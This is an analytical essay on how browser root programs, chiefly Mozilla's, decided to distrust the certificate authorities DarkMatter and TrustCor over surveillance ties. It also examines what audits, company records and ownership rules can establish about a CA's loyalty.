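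The cause was a mundane technical one. Certificates store the serial number as a signed integer, whose first bit is one if the number is negative, and the standard forbids negative serial numbers. DarkMatter used a common software product called EJBCA, which drew 64 random bits and drew again if they did not form a valid serial number. To get a full 64 random bits, a CA had to allow for a ninth byte, which it would need about half the time.

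Rea argued that DarkMatter had followed the rule as written, because each serial number it kept was a 64-bit output of the generator. Matt Palmer replied that, by that reasoning, a CA could keep drawing until it got the number one higher than its last, and pass off consecutive numbers as random. Palmer was right about the mathematics, because rejecting half of the possible values leaves 2⁶³ of them, whatever method the CA uses.

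Rea conceded on 27 February, after Ryan Sleevi cited the industry's 2016 debates on the rule. DarkMatter stopped issuing website certificates until it had fixed the problem, and by 5 March it had replaced the existing ones. EJBCA's developers knew of no attack that could exploit the missing bit with current signature methods, and considered it only a compliance issue.

Other CAs had the same fault. Gabriel pointed out on 6 March that Google had found it in its own certificates and was replacing them worldwide. Hardeman suspected more CAs were affected, since the fault came from the default settings of the most common CA software.

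DarkMatter had also issued two certificates with a site's name missing from a required field, and one for an invalid domain, "apiuat.o". Rudenberg saw a pattern of incompetence. Sleevi was more troubled that DarkMatter had defended its serial numbers until others explained the rule, because a CA should be able to do that analysis itself.

None of this was evidence of spying, since the software would give any CA the same leading zero, honest or not. Thayer ruled that the compliance faults were "not relevant to the question at hand", although they would have counted in a full review of the root application. This made the decision more candid but harder to defend on technical grounds. Google had the same serial number fault, so if Mozilla had cited that fault as its reason, it would have had to explain why Google could stay.

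### Audits, logs and a separate company

DarkMatter based its case on its record as a CA. It had passed annual WebTrust audits in October 2017 and October 2018, and nobody had found a malicious certificate among those it issued for public websites. It said it had submitted all of those certificates to the CT logs, even before it was required to.

The audits and logs were evidence about the past, but they offered limited protection against a secret order. Sleevi pointed out that CT reveals a false certificate only after a CA has issued it, and only if the site's owner is watching the logs. Firefox did not yet enforce CT, so it would have accepted a false certificate that DarkMatter kept out of the logs, even if DarkMatter had logged all its ordinary ones.

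The company also argued that its CA was a separate legal entity from the security business. In May 2019 it announced that the certificate business would move to DigitalTrust, a company owned by DM Investments, which belonged to Al Bannai. Thayer's decision quoted DarkMatter's statement that Al Bannai was the group's sole beneficial shareholder. Thayer concluded that new names and legal structures gave no assurance that the two businesses could act independently.

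Thayer cited The Intercept's June article but not an allegation in it that would have strengthened this argument. A single anonymous source said that, after earlier press reports, DarkMatter's finance chief had moved some American staff to a new company called Connection Systems, with the finance chief's brother as its nominal head. The source said the move was meant to make it look as if DarkMatter no longer did surveillance for the government. If this is true, DarkMatter had already used a separation on paper to hide its surveillance work.

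### The decision

On 9 July 2019, after more than four months of discussion, Thayer announced that Mozilla would block DarkMatter's six current intermediates. Thayer also recommended refusing the four roots and any future application from DigitalTrust. Wilson agreed on 16 July.

Thayer relied on four articles, the two from The Intercept and one each from Reuters and The New York Times. They came from reputable outlets, cited many sources and had appeared over several years, which gave "some indication that the allegations are credible". Mozilla's policy required it to judge applicants by the risk to typical users. A year earlier, Mozilla had removed the provision for weighing that risk against a CA's benefits, so DarkMatter could not succeed by showing that the UAE needed its own CA.

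Wilson borrowed another participant's analogy and compared Mozilla to someone who guarantees a large loan. A guarantor has no real recourse if the borrower defaults, and so should refuse unless very sure of the borrower. Under this standard, DarkMatter had to inspire confidence, and Mozilla could refuse it without proving wrongdoing.

The decision left DigitalTrust one option, which was to become a managed subordinate, with an established CA holding the keys and checking who controlled each domain. This would have let a local company sell certificates in the UAE without being able to sign a false one by itself. DarkMatter had a similar arrangement before November 2017, with QuoVadis operating its intermediates.

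Firefox was to treat more than 275 websites with DarkMatter certificates as unsafe. Mozilla had yet to decide on an application from a government body in Dubai, so it had not ruled out every applicant from the UAE. Other root programs make their own decisions, but security experts told Reuters that Google and Apple tended to follow Mozilla.

DigitalTrust said it had learned of the decision from Reuters. It accused Mozilla of circular reasoning, because the press could now cite the decision to support the reports on which Mozilla had based it.

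### The appeal

DigitalTrust's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019), which the company sent to Mozilla on 16 July, listed six grounds. Under Mozilla's rules the appeal went to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. The committee rejected it on 24 February 2020, as Rescorla (2020) reported in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*.

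| Ground | DigitalTrust's argument | The committee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Mozilla gets more than 90 percent of its revenue from search companies that have a stake in the CA business | The link is tenuous, since the market is large and one CA gives its certificates away |
| Unfair procedure and bias | Thayer's first message mentioned interception certificates, which wrongly implied that DarkMatter had issued some | The message fairly explained why Thayer was considering distrust |
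| Abuse of discretion | Thayer neglected relevant facts and exaggerated the risk | The decision was within Thayer's discretion |
| Discrimination | Mozilla ignored clean audits and applied a new standard only to a company from the UAE | Audits are a minimum, and the policy protects users, not a state's wish to run its own root |
| Legal error | The law treats companies as distinct even if they share an owner | The question is practical: does misconduct by one company reflect on its sibling? |
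| Antitrust | The decision broke antitrust laws | This committee is not the right body to decide |

DarkMatter had some grounds for its complaint of bias. In March, four months before the decision, Mozilla's Selena Deckelmann told Reuters that the reporting was "strong evidence that misuse is likely to occur" (BusinessWorld, *Firefox maker fears DarkMatter 'misuse' of browser for hacking*). DarkMatter's defenders could reasonably have thought that Mozilla had already made up its mind. The fourth part of Gabriel's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019) also accused Mozilla of sparing other CAs with ties to surveillance.

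The committee did not investigate the hacking. It said it would overrule Thayer only if the decision was clearly wrong or the process substantially flawed, and that it should not second-guess Thayer on questions of fact. Its ruling therefore confirms only that a reasonable person could believe the reports.

### How far the reporting could reach

The articles described different events, including recruitment for a surveillance network, the work of Project Raven, and talks about attacking The Intercept. DigitalTrust was therefore inaccurate in saying that Mozilla had relied on a single allegation that the press had repeated for four years. Thayer counted the articles as four independent reports, but two came from the same outlet, and readers can't tell whether the same anonymous people spoke to more than one newsroom. The four articles may therefore rest on fewer separate witnesses than they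 seem to.

This doubt applies less to the Reuters investigation than to the others. Its documents did not depend on anyone's memory, although outsiders could not examine them. Stroud had little to gain by describing her own part in the hacking while the FBI was investigating the project. Donaghy confirmed that the hackers had used the methods the documents described, but that operation predated DarkMatter.

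In December 2019, after Mozilla's decision, Reuters published a longer history of the programme based on more than 10,000 documents and interviews with more than a dozen officials, according to Al Jazeera's *US intelligence agents helped UAE build secret surveillance unit* (2019).

In September 2021, the US Justice Department announced that Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve charges under export-control and computer-fraud laws. Prosecutors described them as senior managers at a UAE company that had hacked for the country's government between 2016 and 2019. The Intercept had earlier named Baier as a top DarkMatter executive and Adams as the hacking team's American operations director. Because the agreement deferred prosecution, the evidence was never tested at trial, but the agreement makes DarkMatter's blanket denial very hard to believe.

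The charges did not concern certificates, and the journalists had found no misuse of certificates. What one source told The Intercept in 2016 about DarkMatter's abilities as a CA was a prediction. Former Raven operatives told Reuters that many DarkMatter executives did not know the programme existed. Rea and the rest of the certificate staff may have been honest.

Any DarkMatter staff who knew nothing about Raven could not give useful assurances about what the owner or the government might later ask of them. The company's denials were no more informative, because it would have denied having such a programme whether or not it had one. Raven had also prepared a cover story years earlier. New recruits first heard that the mission was purely defensive, then learned in a second briefing immediately afterwards that this was what they should tell outsiders.

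To treat the hacking as a reason to distrust the CA, Mozilla had to assume that an owner whose company broke into phones for the state might also let the state use the CA's signing key. Rescorla's committee said that deliberate misissuance was not a foregone conclusion, but was not implausible either. It is not obvious that the hackers needed misissued certificates, because Karma took messages and photographs directly from the phone. Karma also left behind no certificate signed by DarkMatter.

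A trusted CA would have been much more useful for the surveillance network that Margaritelli described. The probes would already have been in position to intercept mobile traffic, and false certificates would have let the network's operators read the encrypted part. This is the closest the reporting came to a motive for misusing the CA, and it depends heavily on Margaritelli's account, the only one that DarkMatter disputed in detail.

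## Evidence from company records and software analysis: TrustCor, 2022

In 2022, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, raised doubts about TrustCor, a small certificate authority registered in Panama. Domain registrations, company filings and the code of an Android app had led them to the company, and other people could look up most of this material. They found no false certificate, and Reardon wrote that he had no evidence that TrustCor had done anything wrong, but all four major root programs stopped trusting it.

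### From a phone app to a CA

The researchers had been studying how phone apps handle personal data, and traced some unusual behaviour to a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code that developers build into their apps. *The Curious Case of Coulus Coelib*, published by their company, AppCensus, describes an app for controlling a PC from a phone. The app sent the hardware addresses of the user's router and other devices on the home network to a server at measurelib.com. It did not have the location permission that Android requires for reading a router's address.

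The SDK came from another Panamanian company, Measurement Systems. According to *Company with government ties plays key internet role* (2022), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in Stars and Stripes, Measurement Systems paid developers to include code that recorded phone numbers, email addresses and exact locations. The researchers estimated more than 60 million downloads of the affected apps, including 10 million of Muslim prayer apps. Google removed the apps from its store.

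Reardon (2022), in *concerns about Trustcor*, explained on Mozilla's mailing list how the trail led from there to a CA:

1. Old registration records for Measurement Systems' website named its owner as Vostrom Holdings. Vostrom had also registered trustcor.co, which redirected visitors to TrustCor's main site.
2. Measurement Systems and TrustCor had registered in Panama a month apart, with identical officers. This would mean little if the officers were agents who lend their names to hundreds of companies, but Reardon understood that they were involved in only three.
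3. Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that sells interception equipment. Virginia records showed that it had filed papers to use that name in 2007.

Packet Forensics had sold interception services to US government agencies for more than a decade. In 2010, Wired reported on its brochure for a device that let investigators read encrypted web traffic with a "look-alike key". Chris Soghoian, the researcher who had obtained the brochure, used the device as the example in a 2010 paper on governments and CAs. Such a device needs false certificates, which a disloyal CA could supply.

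Other links depended on matching names. Wired had quoted a Packet Forensics spokesman, Raymond Saulino. Someone of that name registered Measurement Systems in Virginia, and someone of that name signed papers as manager of Frigate Bay Holdings, a Wyoming company. A partner in both Panamanian companies was called Frigate Bay Holding, without the final "s". Reardon acknowledged that the Saulino who managed the Wyoming company might not be the spokesman. The Wyoming company was formed in September 2020, seven years after TrustCor, so it can't have been the original partner.

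TrustCor's email service, MsgSafe, provided a firmer connection. One of its domains, decoymail.com, belonged to Vostrom in 2014 and to TrustCor in 2015. TrustCor confirmed that it had bought an older email system called DecoyMail and built MsgSafe on it. This suggests at least one past transaction between TrustCor and people connected with Vostrom, but a software purchase does not show that TrustCor worked for them.

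Reardon and Egelman had alerted Google, Mozilla and Apple in April 2022 and said they had heard little back. They published their findings on 8 November, the same day as the Washington Post's article.

### What the software showed

Almost every copy of Measurement Systems' SDK was obfuscated, with its text encrypted and its code scrambled to make it hard for outsiders to study. The only exception Egelman knew of was the copy in a test version of MsgSafe's Android app, which MsgSafe had announced in late 2017. That copy still had the labels that programmers use for debugging. Egelman asked how TrustCor had obtained that copy if, as TrustCor said, the company had nothing to do with the SDK's maker.

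On 20 November, Egelman posted a more damaging result. In other apps, the SDK sent users' data to measurelib.com, but in the MsgSafe copy, the corresponding lines of code decoded to the address of a MsgSafe server, an1.msgsafe.io. The code also contained a certificate for that server, dated 12 October 2017, so someone had evidently prepared this copy for MsgSafe.

The researchers also tested MsgSafe's claim to offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company said on its home page that "MsgSafe.io cannot read your email". Reardon recorded the traffic between a browser and MsgSafe, and found that the server received messages and attachments in readable form. Only the web connection's ordinary encryption protected them in transit. Reardon thought this might be a mistake rather than malice, but expected a CA to get cryptography right.

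Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation tested MsgSafe for the Washington Post and found that it generated and kept the account's private key. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, later demonstrated the problem without technical analysis. Valsorda opened an account, received an email and closed the browser, then reset the password in a fresh browser session using only a recovery email address. The old email was still readable. The user had supplied no secret that could decrypt it, so MsgSafe must have been able to decrypt it by itself.

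TrustCor replied that it encrypted mail on the server by design, partly to help people with slow phones, and that other services worked similarly. Even if the design was common, it contradicted the home page. TrustCor added that users could upload their own public key and have MsgSafe encrypt their mail before forwarding it, so that MsgSafe never held their private key. But as Valsorda understood this option, the mail still reached MsgSafe in readable form first.

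### TrustCor's defence

Rachel McPherson, TrustCor's vice president of operations, responded for the company. In *False Claims and Media*, which appeared 13 minutes before Reardon's message, McPherson (2022) described TrustCor's CA program as exemplary and fully audited. She complained that the researchers had never contacted TrustCor and that the Washington Post had wrongly reported that the company did not respond.

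McPherson blamed a contract developer for the SDK. TrustCor said in its 21 November reply that its version-control records showed who had added the code. The developer had signed an agreement that required a licence for any outside software, but TrustCor found no licence and no approval from the developer's manager. The same person had set up an1.msgsafe.io. TrustCor recovered a backup of that server and found a program for relaying traffic but no sign that MsgSafe stored the data. The recovered settings did not show where the traffic went.

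The app never got beyond testing, and TrustCor had abandoned it more than three years earlier. Egelman called it a public beta that anyone could download from Google's store. McPherson answered that only employees and people with a special link could download it, and that fewer than one in a thousand MsgSafe users had been able to.

This account is partly plausible, because Measurement Systems paid developers to include its SDK and a contractor could have added it for the money. But it would be a striking coincidence if a contractor acting alone had chosen the SDK of a company that shared officers with TrustCor, and had also obtained a readable copy prepared for MsgSafe's server.

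TrustCor pointed out that its CA had not issued the certificate inside the SDK, and called this a strong indication that the CA was not involved. This is weak evidence, because an app that expects one particular built-in certificate doesn't need a CA to sign that certificate. Anyone trying to hide any involvement by the CA would also have had a reason not to ask it for a certificate.

McPherson's second defence was that the CA and MsgSafe ran separately. The CA's data centres were in Arizona and MsgSafe's were in Curaçao, and they shared no equipment, network or developers. A forensic examination had found no sign that the contractor reached the CA's systems. If this is right, the contractor could not have accessed the signing keys. But McPherson herself was in charge of operations at both, so their management was not separate.

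McPherson also argued that ownership was irrelevant, even if the owner were "the devil himself", because what TrustCor called an exclusion agreement barred shareholders from accessing or controlling the CA. Watson Ladd, a participant in the discussion, asked to see the agreement. McPherson did not publish it there, although she gave Mozilla some company documents in private. Such an agreement could stop an investor from giving orders to the CA's staff, but outsiders could not check its terms or find out who could cancel it.

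### How Mozilla sorted the claims

Mozilla responded about two hours after Reardon's first message. Mozilla (2022) asked TrustCor to explain its ownership and the SDK, and to show that the benefits of including its roots outweighed the risks. It gave TrustCor until 22 November and announced the possible outcomes in advance:

- If the questions were still open at the deadline, Mozilla would set a distrust-after date while it continued to investigate.
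- If TrustCor showed that the accusations were without merit, it would stay in the root store.
- If the concerns were justified but nobody found misused certificates, Mozilla would set a distrust-after date and remove the roots once the existing certificates had expired.
- If there was reason to believe that TrustCor had misused certificates or backdated new ones, Mozilla would remove the roots sooner.

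Kathleen Wilson, who had also taken part in the CNNIC and DarkMatter decisions, extended the discussion by eight days. On 30 November she announced the third outcome. Mozilla first listed the facts that it considered undisputed:

- Measurement Systems had distributed malware to Android users.
- It had shared corporate officers with TrustCor until at least 2021. TrustCor's finance chief had also been an officer of the companies that owned both.
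- One person ran both the CA and MsgSafe from day to day, and MsgSafe relied on email certificates from the CA.
- The test version of MsgSafe's app contained the SDK, and a developer hired by TrustCor had access to both.

Mozilla's word "undisputed" was slightly too strong. McPherson had called the claim about identical officers inaccurate because the holding companies concerned had dissolved in 2021, but that objection was about dates. Mozilla also said the developer had access to the SDK's source code, whereas Egelman had only shown that the app contained a readable compiled copy.

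Mozilla classed other links as suggestions that nobody had fully substantiated or refuted, such as the claim that one man had been chief executive of both TrustCor and Measurement Systems. A business directory listed him as chief executive of Measurement Systems, but the LinkedIn profile that Mozilla cited for his role at TrustCor described him as a co-founder and digital strategist. Such directories can be wrong, and Reardon had said he did not know where this one got its data.

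Mozilla said there was no evidence that TrustCor had misissued certificates for websites or email. Chrome's root program had studied TrustCor's website certificates and found no signs of misissuance either.

The most serious allegation, which is not in Mozilla's findings, came from an anonymous person familiar with Packet Forensics' work. The person told the Washington Post that the company had used TrustCor's certificate process and MsgSafe to intercept communications and help the US government catch suspected terrorists. The person said the company did this only against important targets and for short periods. A lawyer for Packet Forensics said it had no business relationship with TrustCor but declined to say whether it had one in the past. McPherson denied that TrustCor had ever cooperated with a government's request for information or helped anyone monitor its customers.

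One anonymous source's account implies that TrustCor was a working part of an interception operation, but it came with no supporting certificate or document, and Stars and Stripes gave no detail that an outsider could check. Mozilla's findings did not mention Packet Forensics. Mozilla based its decision on TrustCor's close ties "through ownership and operation" to a company that distributed malware, and left open whether TrustCor had helped American intelligence.

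Mozilla also had to weigh the risk against what TrustCor offered. TrustCor's statement of benefits relied heavily on MsgSafe, but Mozilla thought the SDK and the false encryption claim had discredited MsgSafe. Most of TrustCor's website certificates were for domains belonging to one company, No-IP, whose service gives a fixed name to computers with changing internet addresses. Removing TrustCor would therefore disrupt relatively few people.

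### Why the replies cost TrustCor support

Some participants in Mozilla's discussion were unsure about the spyware link but lost trust in TrustCor because of its replies. Valsorda wrote on 27 November that, apart from that link, the original concerns had not seemed enough to justify distrust. After reading McPherson's answers, he could not tell whether the link had been explained or "drowned and misdirected". He found her messages combative and condescending, and had no trust left in the company's operations. Cynthia Revström, another participant, said much the same.

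Accounts of where TrustCor was based, for example, conflicted. Its website advertised a "geo-jurisdiction advantage" and described technical operations in Curaçao, but its CA was run from Arizona. Its audit reports described operations in Toronto. Apple (2022) noted that the listed Toronto address seemed to be a row of shops, including a UPS Store, and that the company had ceased activity there in 2016, according to Ontario's records.

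McPherson said that TrustCor's Canadian staff worked remotely and that the company kept a mailing address and secure storage in Ontario. When Reardon asked in which countries TrustCor was a legal entity, McPherson named Panama, then said that the full structure was partly confidential and too complicated for a public discussion. Kurt Seifried, who owned a Canadian company, asked for a simple list of any Canadian entities. McPherson replied that TrustCor had not had a legal entity in Canada since 2016 and that its staff in Canada and the United States worked as contractors.

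Some of her answers also contradicted earlier ones:

| Subject | McPherson on 8 November | McPherson on 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Shared officers | TrustCor's officers did not overlap with those of the other companies, "for certain" | TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investors, which TrustCor's own officers had learned only recently |
| Ownership | The same beneficial owners for seven years | Ownership passed to employees in 2021 |
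| trustcor.co | Someone else had registered it, and TrustCor forced its sale through legal action | It was registered through the DecoyMail software, which still used the previous owner's account |

McPherson wrote the first reply within hours, and said she had not yet researched the company records. That could explain why the account of the officers changed. It less easily explains the change in the account of the domain, because the first version included a legal dispute that was missing from the second.

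TrustCor had defenders, including Dimitris Zacharopoulos, who had worked with its staff on industry security rules. He said one of them had contributed actively and pushed for higher standards. He thought TrustCor had handled four earlier incidents properly, and he sympathized with anyone answering so many questions while a business and its employees' jobs were at stake. McPherson also had reason to feel attacked, because Egelman suggested that she was the victim of a scam and in denial about it, while stressing that this was only a possibility.

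Evasive answers are poor evidence of spying. An innocent company whose lawyers feared a lawsuit might have answered the same way, especially if a founder had recently died, as one of TrustCor's had, and a well-prepared front company might have answered briefly and politely. But the replies, more for their contradictions than their tone, did bear on whether TrustCor could be a reliable CA, because root programs depend on CAs to report their own mistakes and explain them accurately.

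Ristić (2022), in *TrustCor Not Trusted*, concluded that there was "no smoking gun" and that TrustCor was removed because of its unsatisfactory replies, circumstantial evidence and its small market share. This explanation fits Valsorda's reasoning and much of Google's, but it fits Mozilla's less well, because Mozilla gave the corporate ties as its main reason and used McPherson's replies chiefly to confirm them.

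### Four decisions

The root programs reached similar results for different stated reasons.

| Root program | Certificates it stopped accepting | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Those issued after 1 November 2022, according to McPherson | None given in Mozilla's discussion |
| Mozilla | Those dated after 30 November 2022 | Ties to a malware distributor, and risks that outweighed the benefits |
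| Apple | Those issued on or after 1 December 2022 | Problems with TrustCor's audits |
| Chrome | All of them, from about 7 March 2023 | Loss of confidence in TrustCor |

McPherson said that Microsoft had given no advance notice of its date, and that the date affected more than 1,200 customers who had obtained certificates during November. She asked Microsoft to match Mozilla's date. A Microsoft employee who did not represent the company's root program said they had passed the message to the appropriate team.

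Google announced its decision on 15 December, later than the others. Chrome's root program said the discussion had raised valid questions and had not shown why continued trust was justified. Mozilla and Apple let existing certificates run until they expired, but Google made no exception for them, so TrustCor's customers had less than three months to replace them all.

Apple's *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities* cites only "issues related to its audits" and does not mention Measurement Systems or the SDK. Chrome's team had already raised questions about TrustCor's auditor, a small firm that audited no other public CA. Apple's reason is the easiest of the three to connect with a CA's formal duties, but it doesn't show how much TrustCor's other ties mattered.

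Ristić approved of the removal but worried that no rule had been broken. He thought Mozilla's explanation amounted to "we don't trust you", which would not satisfy European officials who wanted browser makers to follow fixed rules.

### What happened to TrustCor

Mozilla planned to remove TrustCor's three roots after the last website certificates expired. Those certificates lasted about a year, so the last ones Firefox accepted would have expired around the end of 2023. Apple expected to remove the roots completely in 2024. Google took them out of future versions of Android and planned to block them in existing versions on roughly the same timetable as in Chrome.

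Mozilla gave TrustCor the option of returning as a managed subordinate of another CA, much the same option it had given DarkMatter's successor. Other CAs could not restore trust in TrustCor's old roots by signing them.

According to the University of Calgary's *UCalgary research raises questions about internet security* (2022), McPherson described TrustCor as employee-owned and herself as its largest shareholder. TrustCor's website still listed two founders as its leaders, although one had died and the other had left in 2019. In her last message to Mozilla's discussion, on 23 December 2022, McPherson said the company had not had a fair hearing and did not mention applying again. In Ristić's view, a CA cannot stay in business without the trust of all four major vendors. If so, TrustCor's public certificate business could not have survived the decisions.

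### What records and code could establish

Company records were most useful for finding questions to ask. Panama's corporate register showed that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had the same officers, but not whether those people gave orders or merely held investments. According to McPherson, the register was also out of date. Mozilla could treat the connection as established only after she acknowledged the shared investors and sent a document confirming the shared officers.

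Reardon's investigation also depended on Vostrom's carelessness. When it began, the registration for Measurement Systems' website listed Vostrom's name, which was later hidden. A company that hid its name from the start and used different officers for each business might have left no links to find, so clean records are weak evidence of independence.

The software findings depended less on TrustCor's cooperation. An archived copy of the MsgSafe app was still available, with a digital signature that could confirm where it came from, and anyone with the right tools could decode the same server address. The code showed where the app was built to send data, but not who had arranged this or who ultimately received the data. Only TrustCor could examine the server, and by then the backup no longer contained that information.

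Neither the records nor the app showed how TrustCor had used its signing keys. Reardon searched the public Certificate Transparency logs and found no evidence of misissuance, but the logs covered only website certificates. TrustCor's roots could also be used to authenticate email and software, and Reardon knew of no comparable public logs for those. The evidence against misissuance was therefore stronger for websites than for email and software.

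The clearest evidence about TrustCor's honesty came from its email service, MsgSafe. TrustCor, which also ran the CA, told people that MsgSafe could not read their messages, but Valsorda's password reset showed that it could. Anyone with a free account could check the claim without knowing who owned TrustCor.

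## Evidence from audits, self-declarations and ownership rules

CNNIC, DarkMatter and TrustCor had all passed audits before the root programs acted against them. Those audits did little to show whether any of the three was loyal to web users, because auditors examine a CA's controls. Mozilla and Google have since written more rules about who owns and runs a CA, but they still rely on the CA itself for most of that information.

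### What an auditor tests

An audit begins with a claim by the CA's own managers. One example is the WebTrust audit of Beijing Certificate Authority (BJCA), a Chinese company that later applied to Mozilla. According to the *Independent Assurance Report*, BJCA's managers asserted that, as of 19 December 2019, the company had published its practices for handling keys and certificates and had suitable controls in operation. The auditor examined that assertion and reported to the same managers.

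Mozilla requires annual audits to cover a whole period, because a report on a single day can't show that a CA's controls kept working. Under WebTrust, a CA that issues website certificates must be audited against general principles for CAs, rules on network security and the industry's requirements for website certificates. An auditor can use these criteria to check that no employee can use the root key alone. The criteria don't cover whether the employees who can use it together would do so for an intelligence service.

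The CA hires and pays its auditor. Mozilla requires the auditor to be independent and to have either relevant security experience or a record of auditing several CAs. If an audit falls short, Mozilla can demand another at the CA's expense, from a different firm if necessary. This arrangement has the same weakness as companies' financial audits, because an auditor that is hard on its clients may lose them.

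Audits find faults. In *Mozilla News*, Ben Wilson (2026), who manages Mozilla's root program, listed 75 compliance incidents in March 2026. Audit findings were the largest group, with 19, followed by disclosure failures, with 14. None of the named categories concerned a CA's owners.

### The 3 percent sample

According to Mozilla's 2015 analysis of the CNNIC incident, an audit would probably have missed the intermediate certificate that CNNIC gave to MCS in Egypt. The certificate was valid only between audit periods, so it could have been found only in a later sample. Industry rules at the time called for a quarterly check of one certificate or 3 percent of those issued.

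If someone picks 3 percent of a CA's certificates at random, any particular certificate has a 97 percent chance of escaping. For a CA that has issued many certificates, *n* of them bad, the chance that the sample misses every bad one is about 0.97ⁿ:

| Bad certificates | Chance that the sample misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 percent |
| 10 | 74 percent |
| 23 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 5 percent |

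Sampling certificates works well for catching a CA that makes the same mistake all the time, but it is likely to miss one that signs a single false certificate for an important target.

Even these odds overstate the chance that an audit would expose the certificate. A CA that signed it secretly could leave it out of the records the auditor samples, and an auditor who found it might not report it. Mozilla thought that many auditors might not have recorded a formal finding against the MCS certificate, because it had expired by then, and in that case Mozilla would never have heard about it.

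Two later rules make an honest mistake like CNNIC's easier to notice. The policy of the CCADB, a database of CAs that the root programs share, requires a CA to disclose each new intermediate within seven days and before anyone issues publicly trusted certificates from it. Mozilla's policy also requires the CA's next audit report to include any new intermediate without technical limits.

The public may not see the more detailed audit reports that Mozilla will soon require. A CA must give Mozilla its latest report within 30 days of a request, and may redact details that would endanger its systems. Apple's draft policy (2026) includes a similar requirement.

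### TrustCor's auditor

Besides having no other public CA as a client, TrustCor's auditor, Princeton Audit Group, had left it unclear where the company operated. Chrome's root program pointed out the inconsistencies in November 2022, in a message that Apple quoted when it added its own doubts about TrustCor:

- TrustCor's latest audit statements described CA operations in Toronto, but the official list of WebTrust practitioners showed the firm with a licence only in the United States.
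- TrustCor's certification practice statement (CPS) put its data centres in Phoenix. The managers' assertion mentioned Phoenix too, but the auditor's attestation did not.

If the CA ran from Phoenix, the audit firm's American licence was the right one, but its statement left out the most important location. If the CA ran from Toronto, the firm seems to have worked outside the country where it was licensed. Neither would be evidence of spying, but the location of the keys is among the easiest things for an auditor to establish, and a report that leaves it unclear is weak evidence for findings that are harder to establish.

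Mozilla (2020) told CAs that it was verifying auditors' qualifications and would become more thorough. TrustCor nevertheless stayed in the root store until the researchers published their findings two years later.

### What Mozilla asks about owners

Kathleen Wilson proposed written criteria in *DRAFT* on 31 January 2023, two months after Mozilla's decision on TrustCor. She hoped to make difficult decisions "more deterministic" and to reject some applicants before public discussion.

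The resulting page, which Mozilla still uses, divides bad signs into three groups. Mozilla should refuse or remove a CA for any one sign in the first group, "unacceptable". These signs include a reasonable suspicion that the CA is closely tied, "through ownership or operation", to a company that distributes spyware, intercepts traffic without permission or conducts cyber espionage. The wording closely follows the TrustCor decision, but that decision referred to ties through both ownership and operation, while the page requires only one of them.

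The second group contains signs that are "concerning" when several occur together. Mozilla may refuse an applicant on these grounds, but for a CA already in the store it should first weigh the risk against the CA's value. The third group covers warning signs in an application, such as slow or evasive answers, which the applicant must correct.

| Current rule | Case it resembles | Force |
|---|---|---|
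| No close ties to a distributor of malware | TrustCor | Mozilla "should" act on reasonable suspicion |
| No close ties to a company engaged in cyber espionage | DarkMatter | The same |
| A mail-drop address, an inexperienced auditor with no other public CA, or secrecy about who controls the company counts against the CA | TrustCor | Mozilla "may" act if several signs occur together |
| An owner who also funds a surveillance vendor counts against the CA | DarkMatter | The same |
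| A CA needs approval before it gives an unconstrained intermediate to a new outside operator | DarkMatter and CNNIC | Mandatory for the CA, though Mozilla can refuse without explanation |

The page's timing and wording support the link to TrustCor, but the links to the other cases are inferred from its content. Mozilla calls the page guidance and can refuse a CA for reasons not listed there. The binding policy still says only that Mozilla decides based on the risk to typical users.

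Mozilla does not require every CA to publish a list of its shareholders. It treats a lack of openness about "control" as concerning. It defines control as the power to direct a company's management or finances, to choose most of its directors, or to vote enough shares to count as control under local law. The share threshold is at least 10 percent but can be much higher. If local law set it at half the shares, a government with 30 percent would not have control through its shares, but might still have it through influence over the managers.

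The word "owner" in the root programs' records can also mislead, because it refers to the organisation answerable for the keys and need not reveal the investors behind it. The Chrome Root Program's 2024 policy defined a CA's owner as the organisation named in the certificate or the one that holds the signing key. For an intermediate, the CCADB's owner field contains the organisation's name as it appears in the audit statements.

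Mozilla's approach to states has changed more. In early notes on what membership of its root store means, Mozilla wrote that it could not protect people from governments using power over their own citizens. State links can now count against a CA in three situations:

- The CA has ties to the government of a country that scores below 50 on an index of internet freedom or of perceived corruption, and can't show that it has safeguards against corruption.
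- The CA or its owner is associated with a government that forces people to install a government root certificate, or that has used the CA's certificates for interception.
- The government that owns or funds the CA also funds a vendor whose software spies on people without their permission.

State ownership alone is not on the list, and each item on it is only a "concerning" sign. Mozilla could still remove a CA under its ordinary misissuance rules if it had proof that the CA had knowingly supplied certificates for interception.

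### Sales and outside operators

A root program that has examined a CA's owners needs to know when they change. Mozilla requires CAs to give notice before a change, and Google requires at least 30 days' notice "where permissible by law". Both warn CAs not to assume that trust passes to a buyer. Google's exception could matter a great deal if a government took over a CA and forbade it to tell anyone.

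In April, Ben Wilson proposed Mozilla's current rule on CA sales in *MRSP 3.1* (2026). Mozilla now considers whether the buyer has run a public CA before and what the sale would change, including staff, systems and custody of keys. If Mozilla finds new or increased risk, it must hold a public discussion. If it can't complete its assessment, the CA must stop issuing certificates until it resolves Mozilla's concerns.

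A sale does not by itself count as an added risk if it leaves the CA's operations, governance and issuance largely unchanged. This is sensible for ordinary sales, but a government that secretly bought a small CA, as Matthew Hardeman imagined in the DarkMatter debate, would probably want to leave the staff and systems alone too. Mozilla can call a public discussion of any sale, but it would need some reason to suspect such a purchase.

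The rules on outside operators are stricter. Mozilla and Google must now both approve in advance an arrangement like the one between QuoVadis and DarkMatter. Apple's March 2026 draft policy contains the same requirement.

Google enforces the rule even when nobody alleges bad intent. In August 2026, the Chrome Root Program told SECOM, a Japanese CA, that the company had extended Chrome's trust without permission to intermediates run by another organisation, JPRS. SECOM had done this indirectly, by using one of its roots to certify another. SECOM said it had understood the rule in a different situation but had not applied it to this one.

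### Risk alone, or risk against benefit?

Mozilla has described its basic test for trusting a certificate authority in two ways. In 2019, it refused DarkMatter based on the risk to users alone, but in 2022 it said its policies called for weighing the risks and benefits of keeping TrustCor.

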